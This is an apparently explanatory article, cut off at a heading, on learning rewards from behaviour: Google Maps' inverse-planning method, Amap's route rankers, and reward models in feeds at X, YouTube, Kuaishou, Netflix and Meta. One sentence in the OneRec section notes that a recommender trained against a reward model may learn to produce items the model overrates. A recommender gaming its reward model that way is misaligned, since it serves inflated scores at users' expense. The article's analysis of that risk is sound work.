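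Even with these changes, MaxEnt still has to treat every turn to the destination as a noisy choice. The team's new algorithm, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP), does this only for the next H turns, where H is a number that the operator sets. For each recorded trip, a training step works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, finds the highest total reward from every segment to the destination.
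2. Starting from these values, the computer runs H rounds of MaxEnt's backward recursion. The result is a probability for each turn.
3. The computer places an imaginary driver on each segment of the recorded trip. Each one makes H turns according to these probabilities and then takes the best path to the destination.
4. The computer repeats this, but now each driver's first turn is the one that the real driver took, which leaves H − 1 random turns.
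5. The computer subtracts the expected visits in step 3 from those in step 4 and adjusts the reward model. Turns with a positive difference get a higher reward and turns with a negative difference get a lower one.

Suppose a driver turned left towards a bridge, but the model gave that turn a 30% probability and gave 70% to turning right towards a tunnel. The bridge route counts as 1 driver in step 4 and only 0.3 of a driver in step 3, so the update raises the rewards along the bridge route and lowers those along the tunnel route.

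H determines which older method RHIP resembles. With H = 0, no turn is random. Summing the differences along the trip cancels most of the visits and leaves the recorded route minus the best route, which is the update in maximum margin planning if the rewards include the margin. With H = 1, only the next turn is noisy, as in Bayesian IRL. With H = ∞, RHIP is the same as MaxEnt++.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, the effect of an intermediate H depends on where those two split. If they split at the next turn, H = 2 is enough to give each of the three routes a probability of one third, as MaxEnt does. If they split twenty turns later, a model with H = 10 still treats them as a single option at the first junction.

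In 2015, before RHIP, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed a method with a horizon that ignores all rewards beyond it. On a road network, a driver with a destination 5 km away would have no reason to head towards it. The shortest-path search in RHIP solves this problem by carrying information back from distant destinations. It also prevents the infinite loss, since every imaginary driver goes straight to the destination after H turns.

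The researchers found that H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. They suggest this is because people may consider all paths within some distance and make rough estimates beyond it. Barnes compares this to planning the next hour in detail and the next five years loosely.

On an average drive, ten segments cover about 1 km and take about 80 seconds, or somewhat more after merging. Drivers may plan this way, but the evidence is thin, because RHIP's best model matched only about 0.2 percentage points more driving routes than the best MaxEnt model. The gain could also have nothing to do with how people think. A short horizon limits how many small variations of a route the model counts, which may reduce MaxEnt's bias towards corridors with many of them.

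### What the reward model contains

The researchers tested three kinds of reward model. The first is a weighted sum of the road features, with about 3,900 weights across all regions. The second is a small neural network for each region, with two hidden layers of 18 units and 144,000 parameters in total across regions. The third has a separate adjustable number for every connection between road segments, about 360 million worldwide. The final model adds the neural network's output to these numbers.

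All the models built on Google's existing hand-tuned costs. The weighted sum and the neural network began within 2% of those costs, and the separate numbers all began at zero. The result is therefore a correction to the old costs, which largely remain where the trips provide little evidence.

Training also penalises each separate number in proportion to its size, so it tends to stay at zero unless the recorded trips strongly support changing it. The 110 million trips, of about 100 segments each, provide an average of about 30 recorded turns per connection. Traffic is uneven, so busy roads have far more and many quiet ones probably have none.

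These numbers can capture facts about a road that the features miss, as they did with the gate in Nottingham, but they are useless on any other road. This is one reason the team rejected training in a small area and using the result worldwide, though it would have taken less computation.

Training the global model took too much computation to repeat many times, so the researchers chose their settings in nine test areas, including Syracuse, Cologne, Cairo and Manila. For the global model, they tried only horizons of 10 and 100. The final training took 1.4 GPU-years on Nvidia V100 processors, equivalent to running about 500 of them for a day.

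### From rewards to directions

Google computes and stores the rewards in advance, so none of this planning happens when someone asks for directions. Barnes says that the servers that compute the rewards have no access to individual trips, and that the results go into an in-memory database. Since no reward is above zero, a route-finding program can treat each one as a penalty.

To make the search faster, Google can prepare *contraction hierarchies*, which are shortcuts that replace long stretches of road with a single link and its total reward. A search across a country can then skip most junctions. Under MaxEnt, the highest-reward path it returns is also the most probable one.

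Barnes and colleagues published their algorithms, training settings and results on recorded trips, but privacy requirements prevented them from releasing the trips themselves. They expect the same to be true of any routing dataset of similar scope. Even the researchers received the existing system's hand-tuned costs in finished form, "without visibility into the full set of underlying features".

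There is also little public information about the system in use. The paper says the policy was applied successfully at large scale in Google Maps, and Barnes mentions "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Neither gives figures from these experiments or the share of requests that use the learned rewards, and neither explains how the rewards combine with live traffic.

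Google's researchers have since worked on related problems. *Deep Learning-Based Alternative Route Computation* (Zhai, Guo and Delling, 2024) uses a neural network to help find good alternatives to the best route. The network predicts where these alternatives should cross between areas of the map, and Zhai and colleagues tested it in Seattle, Paris and Bangalore. Waze, which Google also owns, began personalising its recommended routes in July 2026, according to *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini* (Mehta, 2026).

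### Ranking a short list of routes

Google Maps already finds about five candidate routes for each request. Training a model to rank these routes would have been much simpler and would have avoided the problem of scale. The team rejected this design because the route the driver took was often not among the five, so the model could not have recommended it.

*DSFNet* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amap, Apple Maps, Baidu Maps and Tencent Maps have also started to build systems in which a fast search proposes several routes and a more complex model ranks them. The ranking model can be large and personalized because it scores only a few routes per request. Engineers can work on the search and the ranking separately.

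Most of the detailed accounts come from Amap, a Chinese navigation app owned by Alibaba. Yu and colleagues built a ranking model for Amap that adapts to the situation, since commuters in the morning rush care mostly about time, while people on long holiday drives prefer motorways and fewer traffic lights. The model serves most of Amap's online traffic.

*SCASRec* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from the company's researchers that also decides how many routes to show. The model was trained to put the route closest to the driver's actual trip at the top of the list and then stop adding routes. In a live test, it halved the share of redundant routes, while the share of trips in which the driver took the top route hardly changed, from 66.67% to 66.75%. The system handles hundreds of millions of requests a day.

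Amap's results support Google's objection to short lists of candidate routes. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the hand-set cost functions that Amap uses to find candidates. One of them adds 1 point per metre, 14 per second of driving in free-flowing traffic, 114 per traffic light and 46 per turn, so a traffic light counts the same as about 8 seconds of driving. In the paper's experiments, the hand-set functions produced 7 candidates per request. When the researchers added five learned cost functions, 26.3% of the top-ranked routes were ones that the hand-set functions could not have found.

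An exhaustive search would avoid missing good routes by finding every route that no other route beats on all five criteria: distance, time, tolls, traffic lights and turns. But with about 48 candidates per request, this search took almost 16 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds using the learned costs.

Unlike Google's team, Zhao and colleagues don't treat the driven route as the best one. They argue that more than 95% of users follow the app's top recommendation, so the logs partly reflect what the app suggested. They use trips only to predict travel times and the chance that a driver will leave a given route. Engineers then define a good route. In the standard setting, it is the one drivers are least likely to leave, provided that average time and distance rise by no more than 0.5% and congestion doesn't increase.

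They tested the ranking part of this system, without the learned costs, on live requests for three days. The share of drivers who left the recommended route fell from 36.1% to 35.3% in Beijing and from 38.9% to 38.2% in Shanghai. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 95% figure, unless that figure counts drivers who set off on the top route and the deviation rate counts any later departure from it. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its training data are from November 2020, so Amap's current system may be quite different.

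### Learning costs for each driver

The closest parallel to Google's system is another method from Amap, *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It learns a cost for each road link from the routes people drove, then searches for the lowest-cost path. In training, the model compares about 26 candidate routes for each trip and gives each one a probability proportional to e^(−cost). It learns to favour the candidate that overlaps most with the driven route. This is the logit again, but over a list of routes instead of all possible ones, so training needs no backward or forward pass. Once trained, the system isn't limited to a list when it searches.

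Google's stored rewards are the same for every driver. In GenMRP, the cost of a link also depends on the driver's past trips, the time of day and the routes the system has already suggested for this request, so Amap cannot compute the costs in advance. It first cuts the network down to about 5% of its size. It keeps the links on a varied set of sensible routes, then adds popular roads, roads the driver knows and motorways, based on three months of trips. The requests in the dataset have about 1,300 links each. The deployed version produces three routes in 38 milliseconds.

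Barnes and colleagues had ruled out running a learned policy for every request because it requires too much computation for many online services. GenMRP shows that a company can at least compute learned costs for every request if it first makes the network small enough.

Wang and colleagues tested GenMRP for a week, with 30 million users in each group. They measured how much the driven route overlapped with the most similar suggested route, as a share of all the road covered by either. This overlap rose from 91.10% to 91.64%, and the share of users who left the recommended routes fell from 15.33% to 15.15%. The changes are small, but the old system already combined four kinds of search with many manual rules, and GenMRP replaced only the search for familiar roads. The researchers describe the gain in overlap as the largest in a year, and the method is now in full use.

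Other published work is smaller in scale or further from everyday navigation. *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (2024) uses a month of trips by 10,000 drivers in Chinese cities, with about 11 candidate routes per trip. Zhao and Liang cite two studies by Shan Liu, Hai Jiang and others that apply deep IRL to route planning for food delivery and ride-hailing.

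Outside researchers can examine Amap's methods more closely than Google's because Amap's teams have released data. The GenMRP dataset has about 600,000 requests from 590,000 users, each with its own small road network, and the SCASRec dataset has about 500,000 requests and 6 million candidate routes. Both are large enough to compare ways of learning from trips, but they contain only the roads and routes that Amap's software had already selected.

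## What does a higher route match rate show?

Google's main evidence for its learned rewards is a higher *route match rate*, the share of recorded trips in which the driver took exactly the route the system would suggest. On validation trips from around the world, the old hand-tuned costs matched 42.83% of drives and the learned rewards matched 49.58%. Barnes reports a gain of 15.9%, which is relative to the old rate. The absolute gain is about 7 percentage points, and slightly more than half of drives still don't match.

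Exact match is a strict test, because a route that only goes round the other side of one block counts as a miss, even on an average drive of about 100 segments. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* therefore also reports overlap, the number of segments in both routes divided by the number in either, which rose from 69.07% to 72.08% on average. Since every exact match has an overlap of 100%, the match rate and average overlap together imply that the remaining misses overlap by about 45% on average. Two routes of equal length with that overlap share about three fifths of their segments, so many of the misses must be substantially different routes.

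Some misses are unavoidable. In the toll example, 60 of 100 drivers took the free road on trip A, and 65 of 100 took the toll road on trip B. A system that suggests one route per trip can match at most 62.5% of these drivers, however well it models them. Any reward that makes the toll worth between 4 and 8 minutes achieves that rate, so the match rate can't distinguish a toll worth 4.5 minutes from one worth 7.5. The paper doesn't give the maximum match rate for Google's own trips, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining misses a better system could avoid.

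The larger headline gain, 24.1%, is for two-wheelers. Barnes calls both gains global, but the team trained no worldwide two-wheeler model. The paper's only two-wheeler results come from the nine test areas, where the match rate rose from 44.75% to 55.64%. The hand-tuned costs were also a weak baseline for two-wheelers, matching slightly fewer trips than the fastest route did (45.06%).

### Where the gain came from

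The paper compares many models in the nine test areas. For driving, the results include:

| Costs or rewards | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.34% | 65.66% |
| Hand-tuned costs | 42.74% | 68.23% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of road features | 45.52% | 69.65% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% |
| RHIP, separate number for each connection | 49.26% | 70.95% |
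| RHIP, neural network plus separate numbers | 50.30% | 70.86% |
| MaxEnt, neural network plus separate numbers | 50.07% | 70.62% |

Most of the gain came from the separate numbers. Using them alone matched 6.5 percentage points more drives than using the hand-tuned costs, compared with 7.6 points for the full model. The weighted sum gained 2.8 points and the neural network 3.5. The gains from the neural network and the separate numbers partly overlap, since they add up to more than the gain from using both.

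The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of reward model. With the full reward model, RHIP beat MaxEnt by only 0.23 percentage points. Replacing the weighted sum with the full model in RHIP added 4.8 points, about 20 times as much. But it did matter whether the algorithm allowed for noisy choices. Maximum margin planning doesn't, and with a weighted sum it matched only 42.44% of drives, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned costs did. Bayesian IRL, which treats only the next turn as noisy, matched 45.24%.

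RHIP's small lead could also be due to chance. The p-value was .051 on 360,000 validation trips, so two equally accurate methods would show a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. For two-wheelers, the lead over the next-best method was 0.18 points, with a p-value of .122. The researchers call both leads statistically significant, although both p-values are above the usual threshold of .05. They argue that their test is conservative because they scored the methods on the same trips, and the methods probably tend to succeed and fail together. That argument is reasonable, but they found no significant gain in overlap.

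The match rate also doesn't measure the probabilities that a model gives to routes. For this, the paper uses the average negative log-probability of the recorded routes, where lower is better. Under RHIP, it was 3.9 for the weighted sum, 26.7 for the separate numbers and 2.9 for the full model. The separate numbers alone matched the driven route more often than the weighted sum did, but gave recorded routes far lower probabilities. The scale of the rewards may explain this, since it affects the probabilities but not which route is best.

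### Corrections to the map

The paper gives three examples of what the separate numbers learned, including the Nottingham gate, and each involves a problem with the map data.

In Spokane, Washington, the map marked a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts block it. The model learned a large penalty for the blocked segment, which moved the suggested route to the correct one, through a designated drive-through. The case in Syracuse, New York, resembles the one in Nottingham, except that the road is occasionally closed. The old detour followed several back roads and crossed parking lots.

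These corrections improve the directions, since a driver in Spokane is better off with a route that doesn't lead into a row of posts. But people avoid that segment because they can't drive through it, so the penalty contains no information about which roads they prefer.

A penalty is also an awkward way to record a blocked road. Tran and colleagues argue that a model should remove impossible moves from the driver's options, because a finite penalty leaves them available. If the penalty in Spokane equalled 20 minutes and roadworks made every other route 25 minutes longer, the system would send drivers down the road blocked by posts. A single stored number also can't represent the Syracuse road, which is a good route on most days and useless on the others.

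The researchers chose the locations in Spokane and Syracuse because the learned corrections there were among the largest in their regions. The examples show what some of the largest corrections look like, but not what share of the overall gain came from fixing map errors. A road's separate number could also reflect badly timed traffic lights, a queue outside a school or a pleasant view, if the map's features leave these out. The weighted sum is better evidence of general preferences because it applies the same weights to every road in a region. It accounts for a gain of only 2.8 points.

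### What the app had already suggested

Drivers had navigation on for every trip in Google's data, so the app had suggested a route and was giving directions. The set of options a system shows a user is called *exposure*, and it affects what an analyst can learn from the user's choice.

In the toll example, the recorded counts made the toll worth 5.6 minutes of driving. Suppose the app had shown 20 of the 100 drivers on each trip only the free road, and all of them took it. They never chose between the two roads, so the analyst should leave them out. Of the 80 drivers who saw both roads, 40 took the toll road on trip A and 65 took it on trip B. The equations become

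w − 4t = ln(40/40) = 0

w − 8t = ln(15/65) ≈ −1.466

which give t ≈ 0.367 and w ≈ 1.466. The toll is now worth 4.0 minutes, although the counts of driven routes haven't changed. If the app had instead shown those 20 drivers only the toll road, the same counts would make the toll worth about 7.3 minutes.

Testing the model on later trips might not reveal the mistake. When the toll road saves 6 minutes, the original analysis predicts that 53 drivers in 100 will take it. The analysis that allows for exposure predicts 54 if 20 of the 100 still see only the free road. The predictions differ substantially only if the app starts showing both roads to everyone, in which case the second analysis predicts 68 and the first still predicts 53. Google's validation trips came from the same app and the same two weeks as its training trips, so they are unlikely to expose this kind of error.

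In their review of travel research, Tran and colleagues write that the routes in Google's data are "selected by a platform and need not reveal population preferences". In their view, predicting held-out trips shows that a model works for the same population on the same network. To test whether the model has recovered preferences, researchers need an intervention, such as a new toll, or data in which they already know the true preferences.

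Some of the gain could come from predicting the live app's suggestions more accurately. Google's hand-tuned costs matched only 43% of drives, but that doesn't show that exposure to the app's suggestions matters little. Those costs rely on past traffic, while the live app can respond to current conditions and offer alternatives, so they don't necessarily give the route that the driver saw. Checking this would require comparing each driven route with the one on the driver's screen, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

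Other navigation data have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues, who used trips from a commercial navigation provider in Seoul, write that it is hard to tell how much navigation guided a given trip. They assume that drivers knew the actual travel times when they set off.

The most informative trips are the ones where the driver's habits and the app's advice differ. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a mathematical model of evacuations, where a planner suggests routes and learns from what people do. If the planner suggests the route a traveller would have taken anyway, it can't tell whether the traveller followed the advice. The trips through the Nottingham gate went against the app's advice, so they are much stronger evidence than a thousand trips along a road the app recommended.

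### Do drivers follow the suggestions?

The effect of exposure depends partly on how often drivers follow the app's suggestions. None of the available studies measures this for Google's training data, but several cover other groups of drivers.

*The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) compared suggested and driven routes in the logs of Tmap, a Korean navigation service. The data covered about 26,000 requests in the Seoul area on a Wednesday and a Sunday in December 2009. Average compliance was 68% at weekday peak times, 73% at other weekday times and 69% at the weekend. Compliance was higher on trips of up to 10 km (75% to 79%) than on longer ones (65% to 70%). Earlier research had suggested that drivers would deviate more on short trips because they know the area.

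They also looked at where drivers left the route. On the weekday, drivers left it more often near the start than near the end, typically by taking a different way onto a main road. At the weekend, they left it more often near the end, where some missed a motorway exit or went to the wrong place near a landmark. An IRL model would treat all of these as choices, even though a missed exit is a mistake.

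*Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) reports a field trial in Amsterdam in which about half of the travellers who received advice from the Superroute app were willing to follow it. Many favoured their habits and preferred routes, even though the advice was personalised.

People report higher compliance in surveys. STRIDE's *The Impact of Navigation Apps on Travel Behavior* (2019) gives preliminary results from a 2018 survey of visitors to three Atlanta-area festivals, in which a large majority of navigation app users said they follow the app's route 80% to 100% of the time. In a US research brief from the University of Florida (2021), 46% of app users reported following the suggested route on 80% to 99% of trips, and another 25% on every trip. Drivers answering such questions may not count small detours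 or wrong turns, all of which a log can record.

The Florida brief also reports that users wanted to save 3 to 5 minutes before they would accept a change of route. If drivers are equally reluctant to leave a suggested route, many will stay on it even when they know a slightly better one. A model that does not account for exposure would then treat their inertia as a preference.

People who use navigation may also know the roads less well than other drivers. In the Florida brief, 78% of respondents used apps for first-time trips and 46% for regular commutes. The Atlanta survey found a much smaller difference, with 77% for first-time trips and 72% for commutes. Someone driving to an unfamiliar place has few alternatives in mind, so following the app reveals little about what they would choose if they knew the area.

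*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) gives the most detailed account of why drivers deviate. Samson and Sumi studied 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, using dashboard cameras and recordings of phone screens, then showed them clips of each deviation and asked about it. The drivers began 37 of the 65 recorded trips on the recommended route. Only 12 trips had no deviations, and the others had 153 in total.

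Drivers gave more than one reason for about half of these deviations. Some wanted to avoid a toll when traffic was light, or preferred a familiar road to a narrow or badly lit one. Others found that the app had sent them to a gated community or a blocked road. Drivers also reported missed turns, full car parks and unclear instructions. Avoiding a toll reveals something about a driver's preferences, but a blocked road is a fact about the network, and a full car park changes the destination. The study is too small to show how common each reason is among drivers in general, but it does show that deviations have many different causes.

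Following a recommendation can be just as ambiguous. Drivers chose the recommended route for its speed on only about a fifth of the trips that began on it, and familiarity was the most common factor in route choice overall. Some drivers kept the app running while ignoring its directions. One took his usual route with Waze switched on because he believed the app would learn it, but after several months Waze still didn't recommend that route first. Trips like his are useful to an analyst because the driver saw the suggestion and rejected it, but only if the log also records that suggestion.

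### What a live test could add

The match rate is still a sensible way to compare routing models. The trips are already in the log, so researchers can test dozens of models without collecting new data or sending anyone down a bad road. The log also records trips that people actually made, using their own time and fuel. Because Google split the trips by date, a model can't score well just by memorising the test trips. If a new model matched far fewer trips than the old one, Google would have good reason not to release it.

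The split by date would be a harder test if the two sets were further apart in time. Roadworks that lasted the whole fortnight would keep drivers off a road in both the training and the validation trips. The model would score well for avoiding that road and continue to avoid it after the roadworks finished. Validation trips from several months later would reveal some of these errors.

Even then, the match rate couldn't show what would have happened on a route that nobody drove. A live A/B test can show this because, if Google assigns users to the old and new systems at random, both groups face similar traffic and weather on average, so a difference in their arrival times is probably due to the directions. Barnes gives no figures from Google's own tests, so outsiders can't tell whether drivers arrived sooner, left the route less often or were happier with it.

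The most useful comparison would cover only trips where the old and new systems suggest different routes. On all other trips, both groups receive the same directions, so including those trips dilutes any difference between the groups. A trip can start to match only if the suggested route changes, so the rise of almost 7 percentage points means that the systems differ on at least that share of drives.

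A test could also deliberately vary which routes drivers see. In the toll example, the app could show both roads to a random half of the drivers and only the free road to the rest. The analyst would then know which drivers had a real choice and could estimate the value of the toll from them alone.

The choice of outcome still matters. Suppose the new system suggests a route that takes two minutes longer than the old one, and most drivers follow it because they trust the app. The share of drivers who leave the suggested route would hardly change, and the trips of those who follow it would count as exact matches for the new system. Arrival times would show the delay, but Google would have to ask drivers to find out whether they thought the extra two minutes were worthwhile.

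## How are rewards learned from clicks, viewing and purchases?

Someone scrolling through a video feed can respond only to the videos that appear, so what the system shows determines almost everything the user could have done. An app's suggestions also complicate the analysis of driving data, but a driver can still take any road.

The user's state is also harder to observe. GPS shows where a driver is, but much of what affects a viewer's choices happens outside the app. *MTRec* (2025), which applies IRL to recommendation, gives the example of someone who skips a video because she has already seen something similar on another platform. Researchers usually treat the user's recent history in the app as the state, so two people with the same history are assigned the same state even if their moods differ.

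A feed also has no destination. MaxEnt's backward pass starts from V = 0 at the end of the trip, but a browsing session has no fixed endpoint, and the company rarely knows what the user came for. Recommender models therefore bring back the discount factor β. They also need neural networks to estimate values because there are so many states. If a user can click or skip each of 20 items, there are more than a million possible histories.

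### Who is the agent?

Researchers describe recommendation as a Markov decision process in two quite different ways.

| | Recommender as agent | User as agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user's history | The user's history and the item on screen |
| Action | Showing an item | Clicking, watching or skipping |
| Reward | Engagement, as the company defines it | The user's satisfaction, which is unknown |
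| Task | Find a policy that earns a high reward | Find a reward that explains the behaviour |

When the recommender is the agent, the company chooses the reward and the user is part of the environment. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, even if a neural network predicts the reward. Only the approach that models the user as the agent is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the strict sense, because it treats the user's responses as demonstrations and infers the reward behind them.

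Some researchers instead apply IRL to the recommender. They assume an expert recommendation policy exists and infer the reward that would explain its decisions. *MTRec* points out that this gives a reward for the system and leaves out the user's own decisions.

### Scores with hand-set weights

A common way to rank a feed is to predict several actions and add them up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

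Each p is the probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this post, such as liking it, and each w is that action's weight. xAI's *x algorithm*, the public code for the For You feed on X, follows this design. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, predicts the probabilities from the viewer's past engagement, and the company sets the weights.

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and has changed them several times since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives a commentator's reading of a release from after 24 November 2026. The weights include:

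| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.274 |
| Liking | 0.708 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Bookmarking | 0 |
| Marking "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Reporting | −234 |

In an example with invented probabilities, a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". For post B, the chances are 4%, 0.5% and 0.05%. Counting only these actions, A scores 0.071 + 0.020 − 0.056 = 0.035, and B scores 0.028 + 0.100 − 0.028 = 0.100. B ranks higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it.

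*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, so the formula doesn't subtract 234 points each time someone reports a post. People have often misread the weights, and one widely shared claim was that a single report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are rare and would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts in this formula, since doubling every weight would double every score. The penalty for "not interested" has grown by 29% since August, from 43.2 to 55.72. But if a like was worth 0.5 in August, as the blog's title suggests, its weight has grown by 42%, so the penalty has fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

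The method differs most from IRL in how it sets these ratios. In the toll example, drivers' choices determined how many minutes the toll was worth. Users never trade likes for copied links, so no record of them can determine whether a copied link is worth 28 likes. The company has to decide, much as Amap's engineers decided how many penalty points to give a traffic light. xAI still defines a good post by hand, and its statement that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system refers to the inputs.

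The definition has changed. When Twitter, as X was then called, first published its formula in March 2023, a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted with approval that the formula did not appear to predict whether users would pause over a post while scrolling, since rewarding such pauses would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By Mick's reading, the current formula adds 0.385 points for clicking into a post and staying at least 10 seconds.

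X also changes the reward when people exploit it. It now labels posts that fish for replies, and according to the label's description, predicted replies to these posts don't count toward the reward. Mick thinks this rule is probably active but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

A company can automate the choice of weights without learning them from users' preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System at Pinterest* (2025) replaces hand-tuned weights with a policy that picks them for each request. In an online test, this raised the click-through rate by 9.7% and the rate of long clicks by 7.7% on the traffic it covered. The researchers still had to write the reward that the policy maximises.

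Companies tend to describe their aims more broadly than these formulas do. Meta's *Ranking and content* says Facebook's goal is to show people posts that they "find valuable". In a weighted score, the only link between that goal and the logged actions is the company's judgement of which actions indicate value.

### Reinforcement learning from old logs

A weighted score measures each item separately. Reinforcement learning can also count what happens later, such as whether a video leads to an hour of further viewing. But a company can't easily try out an untrained policy on millions of people, so it trains new policies on logs from older ones.

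The best-known early solution came from YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) adapted REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE needed adapting because the old recommender decided how often each video appeared in the log. Suppose it showed video A 90 times and video B 10 times, and people watched A for 4 minutes on average and B for 6. The log contains 360 minutes for A and 60 for B, so an uncorrected update would push the new policy towards A, even though people watched B for longer on average.

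The *off-policy correction* gives each logged recommendation a weight. If π is the new policy and b the old one, the update is the sum over the log of

[π(a | s) / b(a | s)] · R · ∇ ln π(a | s)

where R is the total reward that followed and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely. If the new policy currently shows each video half the time, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted totals are 200 minutes for A and 300 for B, as if the log had come from 50 showings of each.

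The weights become very large for videos that the old system hardly ever showed, so a few chance views could dominate the update. YouTube's researchers capped the weights, which makes training more stable but brings back some of the bias. Because several older recommenders had contributed to the log, the system also had to estimate b. It used a second output layer that reused the main network's summary of the user but couldn't alter that summary during training. Weighting can't correct for videos that the old system never showed, because the log has no reactions to them.

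YouTube shows several videos at once, so the researchers added a second correction, called the top-K correction. If the system makes K independent draws from π, a video's chance of appearing at least once is 1 − (1 − π)^K. The correction multiplies each update by the derivative of this expression, K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 10, the multiplier is about 9.1 for a video with a 1% chance on each draw and 0.02 for one with a 50% chance. Once a video is almost certain to appear, training stops raising its probability and improves the rest of the list. In live tests, the top-K correction increased viewing time by a little under 1%.

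The correction makes the estimate of R less biased against videos that the old system rarely showed, but R still measures engagement. A video that people regretted watching gets the same reward as one they loved if they watched both for the same number of minutes.

### Reward models for generative recommenders

Since 2025, several companies have trained recommenders the way developers train language models. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives each video a short code and trains a transformer to generate the codes of the videos to show next. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025) describes the first version. After learning to imitate successful past sessions, the recommender generates many possible lists for a user. A separate *reward model* scores each list, and further training makes the highest-scoring list more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

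In language models, this kind of reward usually comes from people's comparisons of answers. Kuaishou had no such comparisons because each user sees only one list at a time. Its researchers trained the reward model on logs to predict watch time and the chances that a user would view, like or follow. In an online test, watch time rose by 1.6%.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system that replaces fixed rules for combining engagement signals with a neural network. The network turns the signals into one "preference score" for each user and video. The score summarises clicks, likes, comments and viewing. Users didn't report their preferences, so there is no direct evidence in the training data that the score measures what they prefer. The system handled about a quarter of requests and increased time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54% and in its Lite app by 1.24%.

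A recommender trained against a reward model may also learn to produce items that the model overrates. Partly for this reason, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes more use of real user responses. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watches others of similar length, so long videos don't earn more credit just for being long. It reports gains in app time of 0.47% and 0.74%.

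A reward model has to score titles that a member never saw, but the log has no record of how that member would have reacted to them. Netflix's researchers raise this problem in *Post-Training Generative Recommenders with Advantage-Weighted Supervised Finetuning* (2025). They therefore use the reward model to adjust how much weight each recorded choice gets in training, instead of trusting its scores for everything the recommender might generate.

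Meta has used a similar approach to write advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a reward model on the past click-through rates of ads, then used it to train a language model that suggests wording to advertisers. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates rose by 6.7%.

All these systems treat the recommender or the ad writer as the agent. Their reward models generalise from recorded engagement to new cases well enough to increase engagement in online tests, but they don't include a theory of why users clicked.

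### MTRec's model of the user

*MTRec* tries to supply that theory. Its researchers, from South China University of Technology, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and other institutions, start with the example of a user who clicks on an attractive headline and then dislikes the article, which the log still records as a success. They call the user's private satisfaction after each response a *mental reward*, and assume that people choose their responses to maximise the total of these rewards over time.

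In their MDP, the state is the user's history together with the item on screen. The user responds positively or negatively, for example by clicking or skipping. The response becomes part of the history, and the recommender shows another item. They treat every user as an expert at pursuing her own satisfaction, so the ordinary log serves as demonstrations.

The choice model is the soft recursion from MaxEnt, with a discount:

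r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − βV(s′)

V is again the soft maximum of Q over the available responses, and s′ is the next state. *Inverse soft-Q learning*, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns Q directly, which avoids MaxEnt's repeated planning. Once Q is known, the formula gives the reward, and exp(Q − V) gives the probability of each response.

With the log as the only data, the researchers' objective simplifies to maximising

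average of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − (1/4α) × average of [Q(s, a) − βV(s′)]²

The first term is the average log-probability of the recorded responses, which MaxEnt also maximises. It determines only the gap between Q for a click and Q for a skip in each state, because adding the same number to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second term, from which the printed version omits β, penalises large rewards, with α set to 0.5. This penalty selects one of the many sets of values that would fit.

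The main technical addition is to treat satisfaction as random, because the same person may enjoy a video today and find it dull tomorrow. For each response, the neural network therefore outputs ten equally likely values of Q. Training uses the *pinball loss*, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 90th percentile, for instance, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which moves the estimate to a point that 90% of the values fall below. The method then averages the ten outputs to calculate the reward, so the recommender never uses their spread.

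The learned reward doesn't rank items by itself. It adds an *alignment loss* to the training of an existing recommender:

total loss = click-prediction loss − κ × average of [r(s, click)·F + r(s, skip)·(1 − F)]

F is the recommender's predicted probability of a click, and κ sets the strength of the new term. Training raises F if the model assigns a higher reward to a click than to a skip, and lowers F if the skip has the higher reward.

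### Would it catch a misleading headline?

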